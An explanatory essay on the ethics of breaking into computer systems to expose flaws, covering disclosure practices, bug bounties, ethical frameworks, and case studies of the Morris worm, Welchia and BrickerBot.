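# The ethics of breaking into systems to expose their security flaws

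## What it means to probe, break into and disclose

A vulnerability is a defect in a computer system that lets someone do what the owner meant to prevent, such as read a stranger's file or stop a machine. Company staff, academics, hobbyists, spies and thieves all look for vulnerabilities, some by breaking into other people's systems. Those who break in without meaning to steal often defend it as a service, arguing that the flaw was already there, that a criminal would eventually have found it, and that only a demonstration made the owner repair it. People have argued over this defence in cases from the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself across the early internet, to the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company OpenAI.

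Whether the defence works depends a good deal on what the person did. "Hacking" covers at least four different acts, and an invented case helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a small firm sells booking software to two thousand dental practices, and each practice runs it on its own server. A patient who logs in sees a page with her appointments and medical notes. The software checks that she has logged in, but not that the page she requests is her own, so she can read anybody's page by making a small change to the request. Ines, a programmer and a patient at one of the practices, suspects the software has this flaw.

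She could install a trial copy at home, fill it with made-up patients and try to read their pages. She would then be testing her own copy, with no real patient's notes at risk. She could instead try it on her dentist's live server. Once a stranger's notes appear on her screen, she has committed an intrusion, which means entering or using a computer system without the owner's permission or beyond what that permission covers. Her dentist lets her log in but not read other people's notes. She could then demonstrate the flaw on that server, perhaps by downloading four hundred records to show how serious it is. She could also publish the details, whether or not she has done any of the rest.

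Arguments for one of these acts do not justify the others. If patients have a right to know that the software is unsafe, that is a reason to publish, but not to read their notes, since Ines would have learned the same thing from the copy at home. In *Avoid Unnecessary Risk in Finding Vulnerabilities*, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the handling of vulnerabilities since 1988, advises finders to work only on equipment they have authority to use for the purpose.

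That advice is harder to follow when testers can't run their own copy of a system. A bank's website runs only on the bank's machines, so an outsider who tests it is using someone else's property. Probing means testing a system for vulnerabilities, with or without entering it, and even this can do damage. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) points out that researchers who scan the internet can accidentally crash devices or create work for network staff who mistake the scan for an attack.

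### From vulnerability to patch

At first nobody knows about the missing check in the dental software. Patients at all two thousand practices are exposed, though only to someone who goes looking. In March Ines finds the flaw, and she may not be the only one. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) states, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." This is called independent rediscovery, and its likelihood matters a great deal. Suppose a thief finds the same flaw and writes an exploit, in this case a short program that requests each patient's page in turn and saves the results. The vulnerability is a zero-day, one that attackers can use before a patch exists. Until the firm has a remedy, the practices can do little except switch off the booking page, and they will only know to do that if someone warns them.

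In May the firm issues a patch, a change to the software that adds the missing check. Practices remain vulnerable until they install it. One does so the same evening. Another has nobody to look after its computers and stays open to attack for a year, during which anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what the firm repaired. Issuing the patch without comment might draw less attention from attackers, but it could also delay installation. Installing patches takes effort, and CERT/CC observes that defenders often put it off until they learn that a vulnerability exists.

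The patients have the most to lose at every stage, but they have no control over what happens. They did not choose the software and cannot install the patch.

### Whom to tell, and when

Under non-disclosure, Ines tells no one about the flaw, or the firm insists on an agreement that she never reveal it. A company may want silence to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and a finder may hope that attackers will never notice a flaw that nobody mentions. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* acknowledges that data on the outcomes of non-disclosure are hard to get, because the public by definition never sees these vulnerabilities.

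Full disclosure means publishing a flaw's details at once, whether or not a patch exists, and usually with a working exploit. Its supporters argue that users can then defend themselves, press the company to act, or switch to another product, and that other researchers can confirm the finding. The drawback is that thieves can simply run the exploit Ines has posted, while the practices have to wait for a patch or do without online bookings.

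Coordinated disclosure means privately telling the maker or maintainer about a flaw first, then publishing after a patch or an agreed deadline. (A maintainer is a person or group, often unpaid, that looks after a piece of software and issues its patches.) The period of agreed secrecy is called an embargo. People disagree about how long it should last, and two Linux flaws reopened that debate in the spring of 2026. In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft defended the approach by citing ten years of its own experience, in which exploitation became significantly more likely once details were public. Microsoft gave no figures and had an obvious interest in more time. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* offers somewhat better support, citing Carnegie Mellon research that found neither total secrecy nor instant publication to be best for society.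 However, CERT/CC is itself a coordinator, and the finding leaves a wide range of options in between.

Coordinated disclosure became the norm partly through a change of name. Software companies used to ask for "responsible disclosure", by which most of them meant that the finder should tell only the company until it issued a patch, however long that took. The name implied that anyone less patient was irresponsible. SC Magazine's *Microsoft announces coordinated plan for bug reporting* reports that in 2010 a Google researcher who could not agree a timetable with Microsoft posted the details of a Windows vulnerability on a public mailing list. That July Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris called the old term subjective and added that details may come out before the patch once attacks are under way,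 a condition outsiders could verify. Governments later required disclosure policies. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required federal civilian agencies to publish policies for receiving reports, and the European Union gave its member states until October 2024 to adopt disclosure policies. In July 2026 five bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain jointly issued CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which gives software suppliers non-binding advice.

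### Bug bounties and the limits of permission

A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment for reported vulnerabilities, with rules on what finders may test and how. It gives someone like Ines a motive to report privately and permission to look for flaws. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few large companies, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have come to organise the trade, connecting independent researchers with clients and earning money from the connection. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens draw on interviews with hackers and find that bounty work has many of the insecurities of gig work.

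Every report takes time to handle, even a correct one, and recipients can get more than they can manage. The maintainers of curl, a free tool that moves data across networks, opened a bug bounty in April 2019 and closed it at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, called the closure "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). HackerOne then paused submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had enabled people to report vulnerabilities faster than recipients could sort and fix them, as Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reported in April.

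Permission to test also has limits. CISA and its partners want suppliers to open as many systems as possible to testing, because attackers ignore boundaries anyway, but they would let a researcher exploit a flaw only far enough to confirm that it exists. They suggest prohibiting, among other acts, copying, editing or deleting data, entering repeatedly, flooding a service until it stops, and tricking staff. If the dental firm and her dentist had both invited tests on those terms, Ines would have been allowed to glimpse one page that was not hers, but not to take four hundred.

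Suppliers often add a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test in good faith and keep to stated conditions. In the joint guide's sample wording, the supplier agrees to treat such research as authorised and not to sue. If a third party sues, the supplier promises only to make the authorisation known. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that the guide does not change anti-hacking laws, so a researcher could still be prosecuted. Portugal has written an exemption into law, and Britain has proposed a defence.

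It can be unclear whose permission counts. A firm that writes booking software for dentists can invite people to test it, but the dentists own the servers, and the notes stored on them are about patients.

### Two ways of judging, and four principles

Kohno and Acar, who study computer security, and Loh, a philosopher, set out two ethical approaches that people in the field already draw on, often without noticing. Consequentialists hold that an action is right exactly when no other available action has better consequences. Deontologists judge actions by duties and the rights that correspond to them. Kohno and colleagues use a deliberately strict version of deontology, following Immanuel Kant, in which violating a right is wrong whatever good comes of it.

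A thought experiment about a wireless medical implant shows how consequentialist and deontological ethics can disagree about disclosure. Researchers find a vulnerability in the implant, but the manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can patch it. In this scenario, nobody will ever exploit the flaw, and publishing it would teach the field nothing. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but patients who hear of the flaw may have it removed or live in fear. Consequentialist ethics would have the researchers keep quiet, while deontological ethics would have them disclose the flaw because patients have a right to informed consent, even if most of them would rather not know.

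The stipulations are unrealistic, as the three themselves say. In practice, people disagree about how likely exploitation is, and the plainer scenarios show how much the right choice depends on such facts. In the ordinary case, both approaches favour telling the manufacturer first. In a variant, the manufacturer would block publication in court and never write a patch, so a private report would leave users worst off. The case for coordinated disclosure assumes that the manufacturer is willing to repair the product.

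Another of their scenarios comes closer to intrusion. Thieves have published the records of a job-matching company, the applicants want every copy deleted, and researchers could use the data to expose bias in the company's system. A consequentialist would study the data to benefit the many future applicants. A Kantian would refuse, because that treats the people in the files merely as means. Ines is open to the same objection when she reads strangers' dental notes to prove a point. Her good intentions do not excuse her, because in this Kantian scheme an act needs the right motive to count as moral, but that motive does not justify violating someone's rights.

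Consequentialists disagree about how to judge a break-in. Some judge it by what happened and others by what was likely to happen, so an intruder who risked crashing a hospital's machines but happened to cause no harm may pass the first test and fail the second. Rule utilitarians judge it by whether it follows a rule that does the most good across all cases. A harmless break-in might still fail that test if generally allowing break-ins would do more harm than good.

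*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, offers researchers more practical guidelines. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the American standard for research on human subjects, and adds a fourth. Respect for persons requires informed consent and consideration for people whom the research affects but does not target. Beneficence means maximising probable benefits, minimising probable harms and planning for what might go wrong. Justice concerns how burdens and benefits are distributed, which matters when publishing a vulnerability because attackers may use the details faster than defenders can act on them. The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, calls for legal diligence, openness about methods and accountability. Where laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, researchers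 should have an ethical justification for their actions and accept the consequences.

*The Menlo Report* allows a review board to weigh the risks of a study against what users already put up with, such as crashes and malicious software. An intruder who argues that criminals would have got in anyway is making a similar comparison. But a board makes it beforehand and can refuse the study, whereas the intruder is usually the only judge and already has a stake in the answer.

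Five questions follow from this discussion and apply to any case in which someone claims to have broken into a system for the public good.

1. Was there permission, who gave it, and did it cover what the person did?
2. Did showing the flaw require an intrusion? A private copy, or a single harmless check, may have been enough.
3. Who could come to harm? The owner is the obvious candidate, but often customers, patients or passers-by carry more of the risk.
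4. Could anyone limit the harm and undo it? A technician can restore a defaced web page in minutes. Nobody can make a stranger forget a medical record, or give back the hours in which a vital device did not work.
5. Did the exposure lead to repair? That means patches that people installed, not just patches that a company issued, and it leaves open whether a private report would have brought the same repair.

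## The Morris worm of 1988 and the claim that an attack does a service

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm, which spread from computer to computer without anyone's help. The internet at the time connected about 60,000 machines, used mainly by researchers, and within hours the worm had disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States. Some computers ran so many copies that they could do nothing else. Some people soon argued that Morris had done the internet a favour.

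### How the worm spread and what it cost

The Second Circuit described Morris's plan in its ruling on his federal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). The worm used flaws he had found in two common programs, one that handled mail and one that looked up other users. It also guessed passwords and exploited arrangements that let people move between machines without entering a password.

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice. It therefore checked each machine for an existing copy and normally left if the machine reported one. Morris foresaw that programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in a single night. If it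 had reported an existing copy every time, the rule would have added about thirty copies.

When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. The clogged network delayed the message until it was too late to help. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a first fix before dawn and patches the next night. By Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites had removed the worm. It had destroyed no files and revealed no passwords.

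Nobody counted the infected machines. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, traced the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a rate that someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000. Orman's *The Morris Worm* (2003) gives a figure of at least one computer in twenty, or about 3,000.

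Estimates of the cost vary even more. The Harvard researcher estimated $100,000 to $10 million, but $100,000 must be too low, because two government laboratories alone put their combined losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time. A trade association claimed about $96 million, which Cornell's investigators called grossly exaggerated. The Second Circuit recorded costs ranging from $200 to more than $53,000 at each site.

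People who found the worm had not known whom to tell. Many unplugged their machines from the internet, which protected them but also cut them off from the instructions for removing the worm. To coordinate the response to future emergencies, the Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), with a staff of five and more than a hundred specialists on call. It is unclear how much the worm contributed to the team's founding. GAO dates the founding to mid-November and treats it as a response to the worm. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who helped fight the worm, writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the agency acted after a separate break-in on 29 November, alarmed that another incident had come so soon after the worm.

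### The argument that the worm did a service

It is uncertain whether Morris meant to do anyone a service. The Second Circuit wrote that his goal was "to demonstrate the inadequacies of current security measures". But Spafford (1990), in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?*, says that testimony at the trial did not support this explanation. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that a Cornell commission thought Morris might have had no clear purpose. The worm contained nothing designed to destroy data, as one would expect of a demonstration. However, Morris made it hard to detect and released it from a machine at MIT to hide its origin, which counts against this explanation because a demonstration has to be noticed.

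The public-service argument doesn't depend on the attacker's motive, because it concerns what the attack achieved. Owners ignore warnings because a repair takes time today and the attack may never come, but they can't ignore an attack that stops their work. If the attack is mild, they lose a few days and repair flaws that somebody malicious would otherwise have used to do far more damage. On this view, the attack is then worth the clean-up, even for owners who never agreed to it.

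There was evidence for all of this. The Cornell commission said that the security flaws in Unix, the operating system the worm attacked, were generally well known. The commission meant this as a reason not to admire Morris, but the remark also suggests that people had known of the flaws and left them in place. Users told GAO that managers at research sites were often not very concerned about security. Researchers in an earlier study had guessed up to 30 percent of passwords from little more than the account name, and some sites reported that the worm quickly broke over half of their passwords. As for attention, the security researcher Steven Bellovin recalled in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that most people had never heard the word "internet" before the worm. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while altering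 them.

### Spafford's replies

Spafford thought people would have taken Morris seriously if he had explained the flaws or demonstrated them privately instead of attacking. In October 1988, a month before the worm, Morris reported a flaw in ftp, a program for transferring files, and an official fix was available within weeks. He was also well known at some universities and large companies, and his father was chief scientist at the government's National Computer Security Center.

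This argument is convincing about Morris but too optimistic about what a report achieves. GAO describes what was apparently the same ftp flaw. Berkeley responded promptly to the report and sent out a patch in October, but other Unix suppliers did not, and in November and December intruders used the flaw to enter machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Livermore had patched the computers it could and was waiting for a patch from another supplier. Mitre had patched many of its machines, but not the one the intruders found.

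The worm was not much more effective at getting flaws fixed. More than a month after such a visible attack, several suppliers had reportedly still not issued patches for the flaws in the mail and look-up programs. The rules on reporting flaws were also unclear. The Cornell commission found that some people favoured reporting Unix flaws while others feared that reports would help attackers, and it found it hard to fault Morris for not reporting the flaws he had found.

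Spafford also pointed out that nobody needs to exploit a flaw to report it. Even if a sceptical owner would believe only a working demonstration, Morris could have given one on a machine whose owner agreed to it. He was an authorised user at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and Berkeley distributed the affected software. This could have shown everything except that a single program could disrupt most of the country's research centres overnight. He could have explained that risk, and his explanation would have been more convincing once the people responsible had seen the flaws work.

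Spafford also replies that many owners could not repair their systems. Some ran their computers as the supplier had delivered them and had nobody on staff who could change the software. GAO found some sites where the system manager was a researcher doing the job part-time, and others where staff did not know who the manager was. Attacking such owners to make them improve their security puts pressure on people who can't respond to it. The same problem arose later with Welchia, which repaired other people's devices, and BrickerBot, which disabled them.

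Angry customers might still push the supplier to act. Spafford answered that instant repairs would raise prices and force everyone to run identical systems. One supplier did tell GAO that a single flaw could require about twelve different patches, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. But some suppliers held repairs for their next software release, which could take six to nine months, and they could have moved faster without being instant. This is Spafford's weakest reply, but its weakness hardly helps Morris's case, because his worm harmed the customers first.

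The most widely applicable reply is that an owner can't trust an intruder's account of what he did. An intruder who has done damage has good reason to claim he was only looking, so an owner who discovers a break-in has to check the whole system. On the morning after the worm's release, many administrators feared that it was secretly altering files. Teams at MIT and Berkeley worked through the following night to reconstruct the program from captured copies and find out what it did, even though it had altered nothing. A far more careful intruder than Morris would still leave the owner with a system to check, because the owner can't tell how careful he was.

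### Judging acts and counting costs

Spafford says he judges acts and not their results. He asks whether an act would seem sensible and proper if everyone did it, and adds that an act is unethical if its results would be unpleasant or dangerous on a large scale. This test still depends on results, though those of a general practice instead of a single act. It is closer to rule utilitarianism than to the strict Kantian view that Kohno, Acar and Loh describe.

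To show that good results can't justify an act, he imagines a government that beheads a hundred randomly chosen smokers on live television. Hundreds of thousands of others might quit, yet almost everyone would condemn the killings. The example is effective against the view that good results excuse everything. But trespassing on a computer is a much lesser wrong, so one can think that some benefit might justify it even if no benefit would justify the killings.

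Spafford also argues that nobody can know all the results of an act, so results can't guide our decisions. Taken strictly, this would undermine much of his own article. He says the worm took up a great deal of staff time, led to new restrictions on access and badly drafted bills in Congress, and might inspire imitators, and he calls this a high price for a "favor". He can't know that if the full results are unknowable. Perhaps he means that the defence fails even if we judge the worm by its results. His article is more persuasive read that way, although he never quite makes this a separate argument.

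Spafford's exception for saving a life creates a further problem for his argument. Suppose a patient will die without medical data on a computer, and nobody can find an authorised user. He says that breaking in might well be the right thing to do, but would still be unethical, though a lesser wrong than letting the patient die. (His abstract is looser, and calls break-ins ethical in such emergencies.) But deciding which wrong is lesser requires considering the consequences, and Morris's defenders can then say that the worm was a lesser wrong than the malicious attack it prevented.

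They would still have to show that the cases are alike. In the medical emergency, a known patient is in danger now, the people who could give permission cannot be reached, and the data will help the patient. In 1988, the danger was a future attacker whom nobody could identify, and the people who ran the networks were available. The worm repaired nothing, so it could prevent a later attack only if thousands of other people responded by installing patches, some of which did not yet exist.

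A consequentialist could therefore keep most of Spafford's case and drop his claim to ignore results. They should compare the worm with the best alternative, a private report backed by a demonstration, rather than with silence. A report would have brought much of the benefit with a small fraction of the harm. Owners also have to check their systems after a break-in, whatever the intruder intended. Many owners could not make repairs, which counts against the worm too because it reduces the good that an alarm can do.

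The defence also requires the attack to be mild, which Morris could not guarantee. The program had no way to stop its own spread, and its effect on each machine depended on his guess about a ratio, which was wrong. The infected sites included medical research facilities. The worm is not known to have injured anyone, but later tests on pacemakers and on a Jeep on the highway showed how directly such experiments can endanger lives.

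The long-term benefit is also doubtful. In 2003, Spafford found that all three kinds of weakness the worm had used were still common, and in some ways worse. More than a quarter of newly reported flaws came from the type of programming error that the worm had exploited in the look-up program. The best evidence of a lasting benefit is the founding of CERT, though the later break-in also helped bring it about.

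A consequentialist can't accept Spafford's conclusion that a break-in is wrong even when it improves security. They might have to approve of a brief break-in if the owner had ignored repeated reports, no outsider could test a private copy, and the break-in would lead to a repair without endangering anyone. Morris, however, had not reported the flaws the worm used, and he could have demonstrated them on machines he had at hand.

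### The burglar and the arsonist

Spafford compares intruders to a person who walks down a street trying every door, then goes through the drawers of the first unlocked house. The Cornell commission similarly observed that society does not condone burglary on the grounds that it raises concern about security. The comparison suits someone who guesses passwords and browses through strangers' files. A bad lock does not give anyone permission to enter, and a householder who finds signs of entry will worry about what the intruder did, even if nothing is missing.

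*Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems*, by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning (1990), records the hackers' answer that a burglar comes to steal and often damages the house, whereas a hacker comes to learn and leaves the original information where it was. This is a fair objection to the charge of theft, but a weaker one to the charge of trespass. When a stranger copies a patient's medical notes, the patient still has the notes but has lost her privacy.

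Breaking into a computer differs from burglary in other ways too, and not all of them favour the owner. A house with a poor lock mainly endangers the people who live in it, but a poorly protected computer in 1988 could give an intruder a way into every machine that trusted it, so the owners of those machines had a legitimate interest in its security. That interest might justify inspecting the computer or disconnecting it, but it does not give each of them a right to break in. The comparison also misses the scale of the worm, which entered thousands of computers, whereas a burglar enters one house at a time.

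Fire is a better comparison for the worm. Spafford writes that nobody sets fire to a shopping centre to expose a fire hazard in one of its shops and then pleads that the firemen would never have listened. Like a fire, the worm spread beyond its author's control and reached people who had nothing to do with his complaint. The analogy exaggerates the damage, since the worm did not destroy the systems it infected. It also assumes that there is a fire brigade, and the internet had no equivalent in 1988. GAO found that nobody was responsible for its security as a whole. Morris could still have called the people who maintained the software, as he had done over ftp, but an outsider without contacts might reasonably have wondered whom to call.

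In his 2003 article, Spafford compared people who blamed the worm's victims to people who blame an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. The comparison is fair to a system owner who depended on a slow supplier, but less apt for one who had a patch and did not install it. Even then, the owner's carelessness does not make the attacker any less responsible.

### Denning and the hackers

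Denning then worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, which made some of the computers the worm infected. She had talked with nine hackers aged 17 to 28, though she stressed that this was not a scientific study. The hackers said it was wrong to cause malicious damage, break into hospital systems or read confidential information about people, but they saw nothing unethical in entering many other systems to learn how they worked. Denning thought the quarrel reflected a wider conflict between people who wanted to share information and people who treated it as property, and she urged security professionals to work closely with hackers.

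Her interviews show a gap in Spafford's reply about reporting. One hacker had found a privileged account with no password and expected anyone he told to panic and call the Secret Service or the FBI. Morris had a famous father and friends at good universities, but a teenager with a modem might have had no safe way to make the same report.

Denning asked some of the hackers whether they would leave a "calling card" with their name, telephone number and method of entry if owners invited them to break in and gave them recognition for each flaw. Most were interested, and one suggested a clearinghouse that would match hackers with companies and keep their names secret. These ideas resemble the bug bounties and intermediary companies that came later. The hackers' interest suggests that some intruders would have accepted a lawful alternative, but it is no defence of Morris, because entering a system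 at the owner's invitation is not an intrusion.

The account relies heavily on what hackers said about themselves, and Denning came to distrust it. In *Postscript to "Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems"*, Denning (1995) reports that she had since interviewed police and company investigators and found many of the hackers' claims unsupported by the evidence. She now emphasised the work that even a harmless intrusion creates. One university needed a full-time employee to respond to intruders. Largely because of this work, she had moved much closer to Spafford's view. She withdrew her advice to work closely with hackers, doubting that many of them wanted to see their attacks stopped, and recommended better security and law enforcement. Her new evidence counts less against the calling card, since an owner who invites a test can prepare for it and knows whom to ask what happened.

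### The trial and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which nobody had yet used in a case about a worm. He admitted writing and releasing the program but said he had not intended any damage. A jury in Syracuse, New York, convicted him in January 1990.

On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause loss. The Second Circuit held that the word "intentionally" in the statute applied to entering the computers, not to the damage that followed. Morris also argued that, as an authorised user of several machines on the internet, he had at most exceeded his permission. The judges replied that he had not used the mail and look-up programs for anything related to their purpose, and that the worm had guessed passwords to reach machines where he had no account. They upheld the conviction in 1991, and the Supreme Court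 declined to hear the case. Under this reading, an intruder who deliberately enters a computer and causes enough loss is guilty even if he meant well.

Intentions could still affect the sentence. According to the Roanoke Times (1990), prosecutors asked for the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, while Morris's lawyer called him "too decent a kid" for jail. Judge Howard Munson gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Spafford (1994) noted that this sentence fell outside the federal guidelines.

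### Whether punishment deters imitators

One reason to punish even a well-meaning intruder is that leniency may encourage others. Spafford warned that excusing computer vandals because they claim to have meant no harm would do little to prevent repeat offences. Malicious intruders can make the same claim, and a court may be unable to disprove it, but it could look at what the person did. Someone who reported the flaw beforehand, gave his name and stopped at the first sign of success has better evidence of good faith than someone who released a program from another university to hide its origin.

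Anyone thinking of imitating Morris in 1990 would have seen inconsistent punishments for computer break-ins. In February 1989 a federal judge sentenced Herbert Zinn, aged 18, to nine months in prison for breaking into computers at AT&T, NATO and the Defense Department and copying programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Who Tapped Military Computers to Go to Prison*. Morris stayed out of prison, although he disrupted far more people's work.

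Neither sentence had an obvious effect. New computer viruses appeared about once a month in 1988 and more than ten times a day by 2003. Spafford concluded that the deterrent effect of Morris's conviction was "minimal, at best" and that the decision not to jail him was probably correct. The growth in viruses is weak evidence that penalties don't deter, because nobody knows how many viruses there would have been without the prosecutions, and because prosecutions were too rare to be a good test. By Spafford's count, courts had convicted fewer than a dozen people of crimes involving malicious software.

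Some of the people Denning consulted thought prison made matters worse. John Draper, who was jailed in the 1970s, said other inmates had forced him to teach them what he knew about communications systems. One hacker argued that a crackdown on hobbyists would leave only criminals to discover the flaws. Both had an interest in lighter sentences, but the hacker's point deserves an answer, because a student with a career ahead of him has more to lose from prison than a professional thief, and he can't report a flaw without inviting questions about how he found it.

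The threat does some good if it persuades that student to test his own copy, but if the student already knows about a flaw and keeps quiet, the owner loses a warning. Congress had tried to spare people who merely stumbled into someone else's files, but the hacker who found the account without a password did not expect such leniency. Some states had originally been more lenient. California's first computer crime law left out intrusions without malice, but legislators later amended it to include them.

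## Welchia and BrickerBot, which repaired or disabled other people's devices

Welchia, a 2003 worm, installed a missing patch on strangers' computers. BrickerBot, which came to light in 2017, disabled strangers' cameras and modems. Unlike the Morris worm, both programs changed the machines they entered so that criminals could no longer use them. This makes the public-service defence easier to argue, because the benefit doesn't depend on the owner responding to a warning.

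### Welchia's repairs

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft issued a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many people did not install it, and on 11 August a malicious worm called Blaster began to spread through the flaw, infecting more than 100,000 computers within a week. A week after Blaster appeared, someone released Welchia, also known as Nachi, which spread through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster if it was there, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, took it for a misguided attempt to do good.

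Welchia then looked for more computers to enter, which caused most of the trouble. Each copy sent signals to one address after another to see which machines would answer, and the traffic clogged whole networks. The security company Symantec told ITWeb that Welchia was severely disrupting large companies, where some staff could not reach critical systems, and preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Smarter MSP, a trade blog and so a weaker source, says the traffic also shut down the US Navy's unclassified network.

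The repair was unreliable too. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia "improperly installs" the patch, so owners still had to check their machines. Some companies also delay installing a patch until they have tested it with their own software, and Welchia took that decision away from them.

Unlike Morris, Welchia's author programmed the worm to delete itself on a set date, 1 January 2004, but that still gave it more than four months to flood networks. Welchia also didn't eradicate Blaster, which was still spreading from tens of thousands of networks a year later, even though millions of people had by then downloaded a removal tool from Microsoft. Blaster might have infected more computers without Welchia, but nobody knows how many more.

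### BrickerBot and its author's numbers

In the autumn of 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over huge numbers of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers and make them send traffic to the same targets. A group of hijacked devices under one person's control is called a botnet. On 21 October a Mirai botnet overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many well-known sites became unreachable.

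An unidentified person who called himself Janit0r responded by attacking the same kinds of device. According to Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*, he said his program first tried to secure a device without damaging it. If that failed, the program disabled the device, sometimes permanently. (Technicians call a dead device "bricked", because it is as useful as a brick.)

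Silicon UK reports that Janit0r claimed about 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than two million by late April. In December he announced his retirement in *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), which put the total at over ten million. Outsiders could confirm very little of this. *BrickerBot*, by the security company Radware, describes 1,895 attempts over four days in March 2017 against decoy devices that the company had set up to attract attacks. Those records prove that the program existed and was destructive, but they don't show how many real devices it reached.

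An outage in India in late July 2017 allows a rough check of Janit0r's figures. Janit0r claimed to have disabled a few hundred thousand modems belonging to customers of the state-owned telecoms companies BSNL and MTNL. Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, gives about 60,000 modems at BSNL and 10,000 customers at MTNL. While the attack was still going on, BSNL's chairman spoke of nearly 2,000 modems, according to Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017). He had reason to give a low figure, as Janit0r had to give a high one. BrickerBot may also not have been the only cause. Bose notes that some of the modems redirected people to advertising and pornography, which is odd for a program meant to take modems offline.

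It is just as hard to say who caused a larger outage in November 2016, when more than a million routers failed at Deutsche Telekom. *Global attack on routers* (Sailer, 2017), the company's own account, blames someone who crashed the routers by accident while trying to build a botnet. Janit0r says he was cutting routers off at the time to keep them out of Mirai's reach, and both accounts could be true.

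### Whether destroying devices makes anyone careful

When a camera joins a botnet, its owner may never notice, because it keeps filming while it helps knock a stranger's website offline. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay extra for a secure camera, and makers have little reason to design one. The deterrence argument is that destroying insecure devices would change this, because owners would complain, demand refunds and switch to brands that survive, forcing makers to take more care. Janit0r hoped that dangerous devices would become "the merchant's and manufacturer's problem rather than our problem". He told a journalist quoted by Gizmodo Australia that nine in ten of the cameras he had examined from one brand still had the factory login, and that shops would immediately withdraw a power tool whose safety feature failed that often.

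A hypothetical example shows how the argument can fail. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 cameras at $40 each, and a secure design would have cost it $2 more per camera, or $200,000. An attacker destroys 10,000 of them. The company replaces one in ten for free, at $25 each, or $25,000 in total. The other 9,000 owners lose $360,000 between them. A third of these owners don't know why their camera died and buy the same model again. The company earns $10 on each sale, or $30,000, so the attack leaves it $5,000 better off.

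Bad publicity could reverse this result, but the company would have to lose about 20,000 sales to match the cost of the secure design. A law entitling every owner to a replacement would also reverse it, since 10,000 replacements would cost $250,000. But a government willing to pass such a law could instead order a recall, which would make destroying the cameras unnecessary.

Something similar happened at Sierra Tel, a small internet provider in California, in April 2017. Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* describes customers queuing with dead modems while technicians worked around the clock to reinstall the software. The company used up its stock of 1,500 modems and tried to order 2,000 more, but the manufacturer had almost none left because so many providers wanted replacements. Customers also lost their telephone service, according to SC Media's *IoT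 malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*. The immediate harm therefore fell on the provider and its customers, while the manufacturer received new orders. According to Slashdot's *US ISP Goes Down As Two Malware Families Go To War*, Janit0r said BrickerBot was active on the network at the time, but that other malware had just infected the same modems and might be partly responsible.

Sierra Tel told its customers that attackers had exploited a weakness in the modems. Janit0r admired the company's honesty and complained that it received little but criticism for it. He believed that most providers blamed such outages on power surges or faulty updates. If he was right, his strategy had a serious problem, because customers who never learn why a device failed can't hold its maker responsible.

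Many of those customers could not have prevented the failure, as Spafford had said of many computer owners in 1988. BSNL blamed people who had kept the factory password. But Loeb (2017) reports that modems with new passwords were still vulnerable, and that Janit0r himself said customers could do little because the network had left open a channel for managing modems remotely. He therefore knew he was breaking the modems of people who were not at fault.

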